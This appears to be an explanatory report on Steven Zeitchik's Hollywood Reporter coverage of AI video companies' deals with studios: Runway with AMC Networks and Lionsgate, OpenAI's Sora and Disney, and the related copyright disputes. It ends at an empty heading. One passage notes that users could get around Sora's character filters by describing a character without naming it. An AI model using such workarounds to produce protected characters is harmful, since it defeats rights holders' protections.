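# Steven Zeitchik's Hollywood Reporter coverage of generative video and AI companies' deals with studios

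## Zeitchik's job at The Hollywood Reporter and the evidence he works with

Steven Zeitchik has been senior editor for technology and politics at The Hollywood Reporter, a trade magazine for the American film and television business, since March 2025. He covers how companies that sell generative video (video an AI model produces from a text prompt, a picture or existing footage) look for customers and partners among the studios. The two most important of these companies are Runway and OpenAI. Runway, a New York start-up, has made deals with AMC Networks and Lionsgate. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, released a video generator named Sora in December 2024 and has since closed it. Other writers at the magazine also cover the subject, and its 2024 stories on Sora and on Runway's first agreement with Lionsgate came out before Zeitchik arrived.

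### From film reporter to technology editor

Zeitchik covered entertainment before he covered AI. After working at Variety and The Hollywood Reporter, he covered film and the wider entertainment business for the Los Angeles Times from 2009 to 2017. One of his last stories as a staff writer there, from September 2017, was about Hollywood figures joining the largest US cinema chain in a virtual reality venture. He then spent six years at the Washington Post, where he worked on the technology team and also reported on relations between Hollywood and the White House during Donald Trump's first term. He returned to The Hollywood Reporter in 2025.

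Roush (2025) reprinted the magazine's announcement in *Hollywood Reporter names Zeitchik senior editor for tech and politics*. The editors assigned Zeitchik to "critical subjects impacting the entertainment world such as artificial intelligence and technology" and kept him on The Race, the magazine's awards columns. They also mentioned his certificate in AI from MIT's Sloan School of Management. Sloan is a business school, which fits an assignment that has much more to do with how the technology affects an industry than with how engineers build it.

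He was already running a newsletter, *Mind and Iron*, when he took the job. Its stated aim, according to the profile *Steven Zeitchik* by MaRS, a Toronto innovation centre, is to examine technological change "from a human perspective". The subjects range well beyond film. In spring 2025 it ran items on gene editing, vaccines and the Pope's remarks on AI, as well as one on computers imitating the animator Hayao Miyazaki (4 April) and another advertising "the argument for machine-generated movies" (11 April). A reporter with this perspective will tend to ask how a studio's savings affect its illustrators.

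### What Zeitchik thinks AI will do to film

Zeitchik wrote an essay for the magazine called "Savior or Slayer?" and discussed it on 12 June 2026 in *YouTube at the movies* (2026), an episode of Vox's daily news podcast, Today, Explained. The host complained that the essay never picked one. Zeitchik agreed, then went further than he had in the essay, saying AI would "slay huge parts of the industry or at least transform them". He expected physical sets to change and more routine programmes to rely heavily on AI. He thought most films and episodes would make significant use of AI within a few years, often with a person still in charge. These are guesses informed by talking to the people involved, without figures to back them.

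Matt Stone, the co-creator of *South Park*, told Zeitchik that AI should do what a person can't, since people are available for the rest. Stone's company, Deep Voodoo, made a fake Donald Trump for *South Park* and made actors look younger in the series *Ted*. Zeitchik doesn't object to these uses, but he worries about AI taking over work that people already do. His example is Martin Scorsese, who has endorsed AI for storyboards, the drawings that plan a film shot by shot. Scorsese argues that the tool saves production time and spares the crew. Zeitchik answered that concept illustrators and designers make their living from this work, and that once a production automates it, "nothing is off limits".

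The distinction is harder to apply than it sounds. James Cameron, the director of *Avatar*, wants AI to halve the cost of effects-heavy films by helping artists finish shots twice as fast, and says this doesn't mean laying off half of them. But a shot that takes half the time needs half the labour, so whether anyone loses a job depends on whether studios order twice as many shots, which Cameron cannot promise.

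Zeitchik is more hopeful about newcomers. On 16 June 2026 he discussed the film *Dreams of Violets* on KQED, a San Francisco public radio station, for *In a World Run by Algorithms, Hollywood Fights for Its Soul*. A British-Iranian filmmaker and engineer generated the 75-minute film, about the January 2026 protests in Tehran, in his apartment for $2,000. Zeitchik called it exciting that somebody with no budget and no access to Iran could make such a film, and asked what would happen to the people who would normally have worked on it. He had seen it at New York's Tribeca Festival, and recalled that the audience tittered when the closing credits listed the same name over and over.

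### How a generative video model works

A video model is a neural network, a very large collection of adjustable numbers that turns one set of figures into another. Most current models use a method called diffusion. The developer collects an enormous number of captioned clips (the training data) and adds random noise to them, like static on an old television. The network learns to estimate the noise, so that subtracting the estimate recovers the clip. After each attempt, the training program adjusts the numbers slightly to reduce the error. After many repetitions, the network can remove noise from footage of almost anything in a way that fits a caption.

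To generate a new clip, the program reverses this process. A user types a prompt, such as a horse running through an open field, and the program starts with pure noise. Guided by the prompt, the network removes a little noise at a time until a clean clip remains. It processes the frames together, which helps keep the horse's appearance consistent from one second to the next.

Keeping a character the same from one shot to another is harder, and film depends on it. To do this, a user can supply reference pictures along with the text. Runway promoted its Gen-4 model, released in March 2025, on its ability to keep characters consistent.

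The finished network doesn't store its training clips as files, but it can still produce a recognisable cartoon character on request. This raises the copyright questions of whether the developer had the right to train on the films and whether a particular output copies a protected work. A company could win on the first question and lose on the second. A custom model, which a developer trains further on one studio's own library for that studio's use, makes the first question less serious but doesn't settle it, because the underlying model has already learned from other people's material.

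Zeitchik gave KQED's listeners a simpler version, comparing a filmmaker who asks Runway for a scene to someone who asks ChatGPT for a thank-you note. He said the companies' sales pitch rested on their models having trained on "millions and millions of images and videos across the history of cinema", which the people who made that work might reasonably object to.

Three graduates of a New York University arts and technology programme founded Runway in 2018, including Cristóbal Valenzuela, its chief executive. Investors valued Runway at over $3 billion in April 2025 and at $5.3 billion in February 2026. It sells mainly to people who make films, advertisements and other video, and holds an annual festival of AI films. OpenAI had a far larger business in chatbots before it entered video, and it aimed Sora at the general public as well as at professionals. It didn't depend on the film industry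 when it approached the studios and asked for their trust.

### Why studios want it and what they fear

The Taipei Times (2026) put the cost of high-end film and television at roughly $500,000 to $1 million per finished minute. *Dreams of Violets* cost about $27 a minute. The comparison is tilted in AI's favor because the film's $2,000 budget presumably leaves out the director's own time and the film has no continuous story. But even a thousand times its cost per minute would be far below the studio price.

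Generative video can save studios money before a film is shot. In a New York magazine feature that Longreads excerpted, Lila Shapiro describes the Lionsgate executive Michael Burns asking Valenzuela for a trailer for a film that nobody had shot. Burns planned to sell the film in advance using generated scenes, then make it for perhaps $10 million and have it look as if it cost closer to $100 million. A more modest use is pre-visualization, the making of rough images or clips to plan a scene before filming. Studios can also use the technology for marketing. Zeitchik's June 2025 article on AMC Networks described promotional images made "without the need to spend added time and money" on a physical shoot. The A.V. Club's *AI advertising tip of the iceberg for AMC Networks new partnership* includes that line.

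Albergotti (2026) argued in *Hollywood shouldn't fear AI* that AI already makes visual effects cheaper and faster, and that this will let more artists make more films. Duke University's technology policy researchers also count shorter production cycles among the benefits, but they cite a YouGov poll in which audiences were much less willing to accept AI when it generated new characters and footage or replaced actors. A studio that used AI in these ways could therefore lose some of its production savings at the box office.

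Studios own the libraries that AI developers want to train their models on, so they have a reason for caution unrelated to audiences. *OpenAI can't afford to ignore Hollywood's warning* (Steinberg, 2025) relayed a Bloomberg report that studios turned down Sora partnerships early that year because they worried about OpenAI's use of their data and a backlash from unions. Performers also worry about the use of their likeness, meaning their recognisable face, body or voice. MPR News' *Hollywood pushes OpenAI for consent* (2025) described Sora recreations of two dead performers, Robin Williams and Tupac Shakur.

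Los Angeles County has lost more than a quarter of its film and television jobs since 2022, and production jobs fell by over 35% between October 2022 and February 2026, according to Duke University. AI can't be blamed for all of these losses, because the count begins before Runway released its first video model and includes the long strikes of 2023. But the losses explain why crews hear "efficiency" as a threat. IATSE, the union for many behind-the-scenes workers, accepts AI as a tool for its members provided that none of them lose their jobs to it.

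Even so, the industry has moved toward AI. By March 2026, Axios' *Hollywood reframes AI as infrastructure, not replacement* (2026) described a shift from resistance to experimentation to selective adoption, and cited Netflix's agreement to buy Ben Affleck's AI start-up. In July, The Citizen's *A once wary Hollywood slowly warms to AI* (2026), a report from the news agency AFP, described studios as increasingly open about partnerships with AI companies.

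### Where the information comes from

Much of this reporting begins with the companies. Zeitchik's exclusive on AMC Networks appeared on 4 June 2025, the same day that Runway (2025) published its announcement. Timing like that often means the companies offered one reporter the story in advance, a common arrangement in the trade press. An announcement is good evidence that a deal exists and of the uses both sides will admit to, but poor evidence that anyone uses the tool much or saves money by it. For example, Runway's description of AMC Networks as "exploring new frontiers in AI-driven promotion and storytelling" doesn't commit either company to anything.

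On-the-record interviews attach a name to each claim, so readers can hold the speaker to it later. Valenzuela told the magazine that AI was "a make-or-break moment" for every entertainment company, in a passage that the entertainment news site mxdwn reprinted. Valenzuela's company sells AI products, so it benefits if entertainment companies believe this. An executive's statement can establish what a company intends or wants others to believe, but it can't by itself establish that the product works.

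Zeitchik has long used unnamed sources, who can reveal what companies would rather keep quiet, though readers can't judge who is talking or why. In March 2019 the Los Angeles Times carried his report that the talent company Endeavor had returned a $400 million Saudi investment, which he attributed to "a person with knowledge of the talks". The parties can confirm or deny a completed payment, but accounts of motive are less reliable. Tangermann's *Opting In to Opt Out* cites a Hollywood Reporter story, not written by Zeitchik, in which talent agencies said after the launch of Sora 2 that OpenAI had been "purposely misleading" them. Their account shows how they saw the talks but doesn't establish what OpenAI meant to do.

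Secrecy also makes the public record understate AI use. The filmmaker Mike Bennion told Angelo (2026), in *Filmmakers tout AI's use in Hollywood at the other film festival*, about a request to use AI on a Hollywood production that was short of cash, but was "sworn to secrecy" about which one. If Bennion is right that many people in the industry use AI and hide it, a list of announced deals will undercount the real use, and outsiders can't measure by how much.

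Court filings make a plaintiff's allegations public, often with exhibits that show a model's output beside the character it resembles. The exhibits may show what the model can produce, but a court has to decide whether the company broke the law, and parties often settle before it rules. Lawsuits are especially useful for learning about training data, because a judge can order a developer to hand over records that its executives don't discuss in interviews.

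Hollywood's unions, known as guilds, speak for people whom the deals affect but seldom include. In October 2025 Sean Astin, the president of the actors' guild SAG-AFTRA, condemned Sora 2's opt-out rule, under which OpenAI could use protected material unless its owner objected. TheWrap's headline quoted him as saying that it "threatens the economic foundation of our entire industry". A statement like this establishes the guild's position and gives a fair idea of what it will bargain for, but it can't show how many jobs have gone or how many members use the tools themselves. Contracts are firmer evidence because they bind the studios. The A.V. Club's *AI has already proven it won't save the movies* recounts how the actors', writers' and directors' guilds all demanded protections from AI in their 2023 negotiations, and how the writers won terms meant to keep it out of their writing rooms.

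## Runway's deals with AMC Networks and Lionsgate

### AMC Networks buys access to tools

Zeitchik's exclusive "AMC Networks Inks Deal With AI Company Runway" appeared on 4 June 2025. AMC Networks owns streaming services and cable channels, including AMC, which broadcast *Mad Men* and *The Walking Dead*. Its marketing teams would use Runway's models to generate promotional images, and people developing new series would use them for pre-visualization. Zeitchik wrote, in a line reprinted by The A.V. Club, that this "could help showrunners figure out what would or wouldn't work on the air" without the cost of shooting or designing it first. Engadget's *AMC Networks is teaming up with AI company Runway* also cited his article as reporting that AMC was the first cable company to sign with Runway and that it didn't plan, for the time being, to put AI-generated images in its shows.

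Runway covered much of the same ground in its own announcement that day. Stephanie Mitchko, the AMC executive in charge of media operations and technology, said the tools would "streamline access to standout scenes for promotional use", help with ideas for campaigns and speed up pre-visualization. Runway also mentioned working out ideas for special effects. Access to standout scenes sounds more like searching old episodes than generating anything. TheWrap's *AMC Networks Is Teaming Up With Runway AI* described a use between searching and generating, in which AMC would make stock images from a scene or from elements of a show.

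The Los Angeles Times' *AMC Networks partners with AI startup Runway* (2025) drew on the same executives' statements and also covered the wider dispute over AI. Union members feared for their jobs, and writers complained that AI companies had trained on their scripts without permission, while technology companies argued that the law allows such training. The article also reported that Amazon's series *House of David* had already used Runway's technology.

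Zeitchik's coverage included an interview with Valenzuela and some financial context. In the press statement, Valenzuela complimented AMC on "leading the way once again". In the interview, which mxdwn quoted at length, he called AI "the most important tech of their lifetime" for media companies and a make-or-break moment. The interview contains little about AMC, but it shows that Runway sells partly by warning customers about the risks of waiting.

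AMC's falling profit may help explain its interest in a deal with Runway. Zeitchik's article put the company's latest profit at $63 million, down by nearly half. The closest figure in AMC Networks' (2025) first-quarter accounts is operating income, the profit before interest and tax, which fell 42% from $110.2 million to $64.2 million. Shareholders' net income was only $18 million. Advertising revenue fell 15% and payments from cable distributors fell 12%, while streaming revenue rose 8%, mainly because AMC raised its prices. Like Zeitchik's article, ETCentric's *AMC Networks the Latest to Partner with Runway for AI Tools* connected the deal to AMC's finances, quoting TheWrap on the company's need to cut costs as traditional television declines.

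AMC spent $198 million that quarter on selling, general and administrative costs, which would normally include marketing. If AI images from the Runway deal cut those costs by 1%, which seems generous, AMC would save about $2 million a quarter. Its operating income had fallen by $46 million. The savings would be worth having, but they wouldn't replace the lost advertising revenue.

Neither company disclosed the price. Runway's announcement didn't set a target for savings or name a show or campaign that would use the tools, so it gave AMC no specific goal to meet. Engadget also pointed out that nobody had said whether Runway could train its models on AMC's shows. Permission to do so may have been the most valuable thing AMC had to offer, and the training would be hard to undo even if AMC cancelled its subscription.

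The deal drew some hostile reactions. The A.V. Club observed that AMC used to pay artists, models and marketing professionals for this work. Mitchko argued that AMC wanted to use every available tool to help its "creative partners fully realize the stories they want to tell". Both claims could be true, since a showrunner can benefit from testing a scene cheaply even if a photographer loses a day's pay because AMC no longer needs the shoot.

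### Lionsgate orders a model of its own

Lionsgate signed with Runway almost nine months before AMC did, on more ambitious terms. Runway (2024) announced on 18 September 2024 that the partnership would centre on "a new AI model, customized on Lionsgate's proprietary catalog". The studio's library holds more than 20,000 film and television titles, including the *John Wick*, *Hunger Games* and *Twilight* films.

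Runway would fine-tune one of its existing video models by training it further on Lionsgate's films, so that its output would look more like them. Lionsgate's filmmakers would then generate video with the model and edit it with Runway's tools. According to *Hollywood Embraces Video Generation*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, this would give Lionsgate an advantage over competitors with off-the-shelf models, because Lionsgate's model would have "internalized its own style and capabilities".

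Meyer (2024), in *AI video startup Runway scores a first-of-its-kind deal*, reported that Lionsgate would first use the model for storyboards and later use it for effects such as explosions, once it was good enough. Runway wouldn't discuss the financial terms.

It was also unclear who would eventually get to use the model. Lionsgate would be the only user at first, but Valenzuela told Meyer that individual creators and perhaps other studios might follow, and compared this to renting out a physical studio. Runway said it was considering offering such models as "templates" for people who wanted to train their own. The companies didn't say whether this meant sharing only the method, without anything learned from *John Wick*. Lionsgate gains most by keeping competitors from using its model, which conflicts with Runway's interest in selling what it has learned to the next customer.

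Cartoon Brew's *Lionsgate Signs Deal With AI Company Runway* quotes Michael Burns, Lionsgate's vice chairman, who predicted savings of "millions and millions of dollars". That is a fairly modest claim for a studio, since high-end production costs $500,000 to $1 million a minute, or $60 million to $120 million for a two-hour film. Burns gave the Wall Street Journal another reason for the deal, which was that Lionsgate thought it could fall behind competitors if it didn't move quickly (reported in SiliconANGLE, 2024). Disney and Paramount had reportedly held talks with AI companies too. In TheWrap's *Lionsgate Partners With Runway AI to Create Tools for Storyboarding, Post-Production*, Burns described the studio's mood as going from "treading softly" to "Let's get into this", and a studio in that mood may sign without a firm estimate of its savings.

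Cartoon Brew interpreted the plan as replacing artists. Burns had said that AI would be good for "augmenting, enhancing and supplementing our current operations". The right description depends on the task. Generating an explosion doesn't take work from anybody if the film's budget could never have covered one. But Lionsgate already pays people to draw storyboards, so most of the saving there would have to come from paying for fewer hours of drawing.

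### Trouble with the custom model

By the summer of 2025, Burns was talking about much more ambitious uses of AI. Besides the cheap film that would look expensive, he told New York magazine about repackaging the studio's library, for instance by making a softer cut of a film for younger viewers or turning live action into a cartoon. "Let's try some stuff, see what sticks," he said in the passage Longreads excerpted. He also said he could have one of the studio's action franchises remade as anime in three hours. Cartoon Brew's *Lionsgate Vice-Chairman Michael Burns Claims He Can Produce Anime Films* objected that nobody had yet shown that this was possible.

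That September, TheWrap's *What Happened to Lionsgate's Splashy Plan to Make AI Movies With Runway?* reported that the partnership had run into trouble. Two people familiar with it said a model customized on one studio's library couldn't support projects on the scale Lionsgate wanted. "The Lionsgate catalog is too small to create a model," one of them said, adding that Disney's was too. They didn't blame Runway's technology. Gizmodo's *Lionsgate Is Finding Out It's Really Hard to Make Movies With AI* noted that the anime remake had not appeared.

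The remark about the catalogue is a little puzzling. Twenty thousand titles may well be too few to build a video model from scratch, but Runway was fine-tuning one that already worked, which takes far less material. The problem is more likely that fine-tuning is good at teaching a model a style or a character but much worse at teaching it things it never learned, such as how a body moves when it falls. An AI expert similarly told TheWrap that a model needs as much data as possible to get muscles, physics and lighting right. But a lack of data isn't the whole explanation, since the same expert said that Google's Veo 3, which had YouTube's archive to learn from, still struggled with lip movements and muscles.

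Those were the limits of 2025's models, and general models have improved a lot since, which creates another difficulty for a custom model. When Lionsgate signed, Runway was selling Gen-3 Alpha. Six months later, Runway released Gen-4. A studio that has fine-tuned an old model usually has to repeat the work to benefit from a new one, and the new one may do the job well enough without fine-tuning.

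Jonathan Yunger, the chief executive of Arcana Labs, told TheWrap that a professional production needs several models because each is good at different things. His company sells access to several models, so he has a commercial interest in this view. Discussing the company's short film, *Echo Hunter*, he admitted that some of an actor's performance gets lost even when a model has trained on people. He thought AI was most useful for jobs like changing backgrounds and recreating particular sets. These uses are far more modest than making an anime feature in an afternoon, and are close to what Lionsgate proposed in 2024.

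Rights were another problem. C21Media had noted at the outset that Lionsgate doesn't exclusively own everything in its library, so Runway could presumably train on only part of it. Even where the studio owns a film outright, its contracts with actors, writers and directors may not cover training an AI model. An actor could object to a model being trained on his face, or to a new scene in which he appears to say something he never said. TheWrap used Keanu Reeves, the star of *John Wick*, as an example, but didn't report that he or anyone else had complained. Ray Seilie, an entertainment lawyer, thought studio lawyers would prefer "seeking permission rather than forgiveness". For a large library, that means reading many old contracts before training starts.

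Lionsgate might also have trouble protecting what the model produced. Jacob Noti-Victor, a law professor at Cardozo, told TheWrap that typing a prompt like Burns's would give the studio a "Swiss cheese copyright". The US Copyright Office had said that a creator must contribute substantial human work beyond the prompt to qualify for protection. Lionsgate would still own the characters and story of the original film, so a competitor couldn't release its own *John Wick* cartoon. But the competitor might be free to copy parts of the new version that no person had made.

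Lionsgate replied that it was pursuing AI on "several fronts as planned". It said the Runway deal wasn't exclusive, and that it would use tools from Runway and other companies on multiple films and series, which it didn't name. Runway didn't respond. The claim that the custom model disappointed comes from two unnamed people, but their account fits what the outside expert said about single-studio models, and Lionsgate's reply didn't contradict it. Their account is good evidence that the more ambitious plans had stalled, though it doesn't establish that the model was useless for storyboards.

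### Lionsgate becomes a part-owner

Runway and Lionsgate announced a new agreement on 11 June 2026. Runway (2026) said that Lionsgate had taken an equity stake in Runway and that the two would develop and produce new work together, beginning with a short-form episodic series based on existing Lionsgate properties. Lionsgate would also help present Runway's festival and hold events for filmmakers.

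In this announcement, Runway now described the 2024 deal as the use of its tools for pre-visualization, storyboarding and "final-frame production", meaning images that appear in the finished work. It didn't mention the custom model, which had been the centre of the original announcement. The model may still exist, but since the companies left it out while celebrating their partnership, it's reasonable to suspect that it didn't become very important. But final-frame work goes beyond the storyboards of 2024, so Lionsgate may have found more uses for the general tools than for the custom model.

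The sales pitch also changed. In 2024 Burns looked forward to "capital efficient content creation opportunities". In 2026 Valenzuela, by then co-chief executive, said the studios most serious about AI treated it as "a creative resource, not a cost-cutting tool". Both men may have learned something from two years of use, but "creative resource" is also easier to defend because nobody can check it against a budget.

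Neither company disclosed the size of the stake. According to Broadcast, Lionsgate didn't put cash into Runway, so it is unclear what it gave in return. It may have offered the use of its franchises or its public support. At Runway's February 2026 valuation of $5.3 billion, a 0.1% stake would be worth about $5 million, so even a tiny holding could match the millions Burns once hoped to save. When Burns praised Runway in 2024, he was a customer defending a purchase. The stake makes him a less independent source, because his studio now profits if Runway's value rises.

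### The three kinds of deal compared

A studio that wants a ten-minute animated episode based on one of its action films can buy access to tools, as AMC did. Its artists can start the same day by giving a general model text and reference pictures. The studio only has to check that it has the rights to the pictures it uploads, and it can switch suppliers if a better model comes out. But its competitors can buy the same tools, so any advantage has to come from its artists.

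If the studio orders a custom model, most of the work comes before anyone makes a frame of the episode. Lawyers must decide which titles the developer may train on, and the developer must train and test the model. The model should then reproduce the studio's style with less prompting. This could be worthwhile over dozens of episodes, but it's too much work for one.

With joint production, the studio chooses the franchise and the developer supplies its models and presumably some expertise. The lawyers clear one set of contracts instead of thousands. Both companies have a reason to finish, because neither earns anything from an unreleased episode. These advantages may be why Lionsgate moved in that direction, although neither company has said so. The studio becomes more dependent on its partner, which can be risky. IBC noted that Disney's deal with OpenAI collapsed when OpenAI closed Sora.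 Lionsgate has limited this risk by calling Runway a "preferred" partner and keeping the right to use others.

In June 2026, almost two years after Burns predicted savings, Lionsgate and Runway gave no figure for them. Bryant (2026) reported in *Lionsgate Activist Investor Urges Studio to Embrace AI or Sell Itself* that the investment firm Anson Funds made that demand two months later. Anson also claimed that the studio's shares fall whenever a new AI video model comes out, according to Dina (2026) in *Lionsgate pushed to sell as market prices it as an AI loser*. Anson wanted changes at the company, so it had a reason to make Lionsgate's position look bad, and a share price doesn't measure production costs. Still, it's striking that an investor urged Lionsgate to embrace AI even though it was the first big studio to sign with an AI video company.

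Finished work would be a better test of the creative benefit. *House of David* shows that a professional series can use Runway's technology, though it came from neither of these deals and doesn't show what the technology saved. The Lionsgate series should be more informative, since audiences will be able to watch it and critics can ask how many people made it. Chitwood (2026) reported in *Lionsgate Takes Equity Stake in Runway, Will Mine IP for AI-Generated Shorts* that AI series would be the partnership's first releases. When they announced the partnership, the companies hadn't said which franchises they would use, and Runway's announcement gave no release date.

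## OpenAI's Sora, copyright and the response of studios, talent and guilds

### Zeitchik's part in the Sora coverage

Zeitchik told KQED, in discussing the copyright dispute, that filmmakers might reasonably object to companies selling models trained on the history of cinema. But his colleagues wrote several of the magazine's main stories about OpenAI and its rivals. Winston Cho covered OpenAI's talks with talent agencies, Alex Weprin its relations with Disney after Sora closed, and Katie Kilkenny a Chinese competitor, Seedance.

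Two of the magazine's analyses can't be firmly attributed to Zeitchik. The Week's *Disney bets big on AI, but not everyone sees a winner* quotes one, which called it "deeply unclear how people will use" AI video on Disney+. Schonauer (2026), in *Follow-Up*, relays another, about the shock of Sora's closure. Given his job, Zeitchik plausibly wrote both, but neither source names the writer.

Zeitchik returned to the *Hollywood Reporter* as senior awards editor in August 2024, some months after the magazine's first stories about Sora, according to *Hollywood Reporter hires Zeitchik as an editor* (Roush, 2024). His job was to edit the Oscar and Emmy issues when Lionsgate signed with Runway that September.

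### OpenAI courts the studios, then surprises them

In 2024, months after the writers' and actors' strikes, OpenAI showed Paramount, Warner Bros. Discovery and Universal its Sora model, which could turn a prompt into as much as a minute of video. Until then, OpenAI had given access only to "red team" testers, who looked for misinformation, bias and serious errors, according to the Brookings Institution. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, travelled to demonstrate Sora in late March. The demonstrations attracted attention but led to no studio partnership. When OpenAI's executives visited Los Angeles again in February 2025, they left "empty handed", as Steinberg put it.

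Seven months later OpenAI turned to the public instead, releasing Sora 2 on 30 September 2025 with an app for sharing clips. Users could generate copyrighted characters unless the owner had opted out. Living people had to opt in before their likenesses could be used, but this rule did not protect the dead. Scientific American's *Marilyn Monroe in Game of Thrones?* describes a Sora 2 clip of Monroe riding a dragon while reading the magazine. Its writer had expected Disney to offer this kind of video generation first, using characters it owned. OpenAI had not asked Monroe's estate for permission to use her face, or the television company for permission to use its fictional world.

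An opt-out rule matters because the default decides most cases. To keep its characters out, a studio with thousands of them has to learn of the rule, list what it owns and submit the list before users start typing prompts. Many smaller owners will never do this. OpenAI's rule let their characters in by default, which an opt-in rule would have prevented.

*How Sam Altman Played Hollywood* (Cho, 2025) reconstructs the days before the launch. One big talent agency heard rumours of the change and had to approach OpenAI first. An executive there said OpenAI's team kept promoting an opt-in system that would protect clients' likenesses and intellectual property. When the agency compared notes with others, some had heard that OpenAI would require an opt-in for both, while others had heard the opposite or hadn't heard of any distinction. The charge that OpenAI was "purposely misleading" comes from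 this one unnamed executive. The contradictory messages are also consistent with OpenAI still deciding on its policy a few days before the launch. Either way, the agencies couldn't have prepared their clients for the rule OpenAI adopted.

Within days Sora was heading for the top of Apple's App Store, and social media filled with clips of characters such as Peter Griffin, from *Family Guy*, and historical figures such as Martin Luther King Jr. Newcomer's *Hollywood Sees OpenAI Turning its Back on the Movies* describes a dinner that week in the hills above Los Feliz, attended by people from Lionsgate, the horror producer Blumhouse and AI video companies. It describes relations between them as tense but fluid, which seems right because some of the guests were potential customers of the others.

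Altman soon retreated, promising rights holders on 3 October more control over their characters, closer to an opt-in, and raising the idea of sharing revenue with them. The best-known objections came after this promise. The Motion Picture Association, which represents the major studios, said on 6 October that preventing infringement was OpenAI's responsibility, not rights holders'. Creative Artists Agency (CAA), one of the largest talent agencies, said on 8 October that Sora "exposes our clients and their intellectual property to significant risk", according to TheWrap. Sean Astin of SAG-AFTRA condemned the opt-out rule a day later. eWeek's *Hollywood Is Mad at OpenAI Again* (2025) summed up the dispute as one over control, consent and compensation. Altman had offered something on control and consent, but had no payment scheme ready.

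Luminate's *How Sora Is Prompting Hollywood to Reassess Its Relationship With Big AI* treated enforcement as the test of OpenAI's new policy, and noted that users could still get around the guardrails in "edge cases". A filter can reject a prompt that contains "Darth Vader", but a prompt for a tall villain in a black helmet who breathes heavily is harder to catch. The developer therefore also has to check the finished video for every character whose owner objects.

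On 20 October OpenAI issued a joint statement with SAG-AFTRA, CAA and other agencies, and the actor Bryan Cranston, whose likeness had appeared in Sora clips without his consent. After three weeks of public complaints, which got more from the company than the private talks before the launch, OpenAI said it had strengthened its protections.

### Disney's agreement and its end

In November 2025 Bob Iger, then Disney's chief executive, told investors that AI would let Disney+ subscribers make short videos and watch those made by others. On 11 December Disney announced a three-year licensing deal with OpenAI that would let Sora users make short videos with more than 200 Disney, Marvel, Pixar and Star Wars characters. Disney+ would stream a selection of these videos. Disney would also buy OpenAI's services, give ChatGPT to its employees and invest $1 billion in OpenAI.

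OpenAI specified that its agreement with Disney covered "animated, masked and creature characters" and excluded the likenesses of talent. Darth Vader qualified because he wears a helmet. Luke Skywalker would have been a problem because Disney owns the character but doesn't own Mark Hamill's face for every purpose. The restriction let Disney sign without asking hundreds of actors for consent. The agreement also left out performers' voices, so a licensed Vader couldn't have sounded like James Earl Jones.

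The deal's finances were odd because Disney, which owned the characters, was going to invest in OpenAI, which wanted to use them. DeepLearning.AI's *Disney Teams Up With OpenAI* said OpenAI would pay Disney for the characters at an undisclosed rate. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Discontinues Support for Sora, Winds Down Disney Deal* (2026) later described a deal entirely in stock warrants, with no cash licensing fee. A warrant is a right to buy shares at a fixed price, so it is worth having only if the shares are likely to rise above that price. If Bloomberg is right, what Disney earned from licensing Mickey Mouse would have depended on OpenAI's growth.

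DeepLearning.AI's article also noted that the deal wasn't final, but described Disney as having "bought" its stake. Many readers probably missed the difference. Fortune titled its 2025 article *OpenAI and Disney just ended the 'war' between AI and Hollywood*.

On 24 March 2026, about fifteen weeks after the Disney deal was announced, OpenAI said in a short social media message that it was "saying goodbye" to the Sora app, as quoted in AP's *OpenAI pulls the plug on Sora* (2026). It also planned to withdraw the API, which let other companies build Sora into their products. *OpenAI Exits Video Generation* gave the closing dates as 26 April for the app and 24 September for the API, and cited the Wall Street Journal's explanation that OpenAI wanted the resources for more profitable work. Cartoon Brew's *OpenAI Shutters GenAI Video Platform Sora, Derailing Its $1B Disney Partnership* reported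 that the Disney deal had not been finalized. According to 404 Media, a technology news site, Disney never let anyone make a video with its characters.

Disney seems to have had very little warning. Inverse cites a Reuters report that the companies met about the project on a Monday, and that Disney learned half an hour later that OpenAI was closing Sora. *Sam Altman Says OpenAI Is Still in Talks With Disney* (Weprin, 2026) reports Altman's version, which is that he called Iger and his successor, Josh D'Amaro, to give them a heads-up, and that D'Amaro told him "I get it". The two accounts are compatible, since a heads-up could come only half an hour ahead. The December announcement described three years of Sora videos, but OpenAI dropped Sora before the first one, which shows how little the announcement revealed about OpenAI's commitment to the product.

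Disney also had trouble with AI internally. TheWrap's *How Disney’s AI Ambitions Hit a Wall* reported that Disney had dismissed the executive in charge of finding uses for AI in production, after spending $50 million on the effort, according to a company insider. Disney cited his performance. Someone close to the situation blamed unrealistic goals and "a tech that just isn't ready". That person may have been defending a friend, but the complaint resembles what TheWrap's sources said about Lionsgate's custom model.

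### Two legal questions about a clip of Darth Vader

Suppose a user asks a video model for a clip of Darth Vader pushing a trolley round a supermarket and gets a convincing result. Disney could complain that the developer copied the Star Wars films to train the model and, separately, that the clip itself copies Vader. Matthew Sag, a copyright scholar at Emory University, also used Vader to distinguish these two issues in Fortune.

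Training involves copying because the developer has to put the films on its own computers. The usual defence is fair use, the American rule that allows some unlicensed copying. A judge weighs the purpose of the use, the nature of the original work, how much of it the user took, and the effect on the market for it. AI companies argue that a model learns from a film how light falls or how a cape moves, and that this is a new purpose which doesn't replace the film. The studios reply that the companies took whole films to make a commercial product that can compete with those films.

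Two American rulings about books gave AI companies some encouragement in June 2025. William Alsup ruled that Anthropic's training of its chatbot was fair use, but that keeping a library of pirated copies was not. Two days later, Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta, mainly because the authors suing it had offered too little evidence of harm to their sales, but suggested that authors with better evidence would often win. Neither group of authors showed that the company's chatbot was reproducing their books for users. A studio that can show a generated Darth Vader beside the original has a better argument about harm.

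The clip is easier for Disney to challenge because copyright protects a distinctive character as well as the film he appears in, so Disney doesn't have to find the frame that the clip resembles. It also doesn't need to prove that the developer trained on Star Wars. The model could have learned Vader from photographs of toys, or the user could have uploaded a picture of him as a reference. The developer may answer that the user made the clip, or that it's a parody. The supermarket setting slightly strengthens the parody defence, though putting a character somewhere silly doesn't by itself make a parody.

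A developer can also fix one of these problems without fixing the other. OpenAI's October filters limited what Sora could generate, but they couldn't undo any copying done to train it. Similarly, a licence to generate Darth Vader doesn't have to include permission to train on the Star Wars films.

The Disney agreement might have helped the studios in court had it survived, by showing that AI companies will pay for characters. That argument is weaker for training, because both judges in the book cases refused to count lost fees for training licences as harm. They reasoned that authors would be entitled to such fees only if training needed permission. The argument is much stronger for characters, because Lucasfilm, which Disney bought in 2012, was licensing Vader to toy and game makers decades before AI could generate images of him.

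### Runway's training data and the studios' lawsuits

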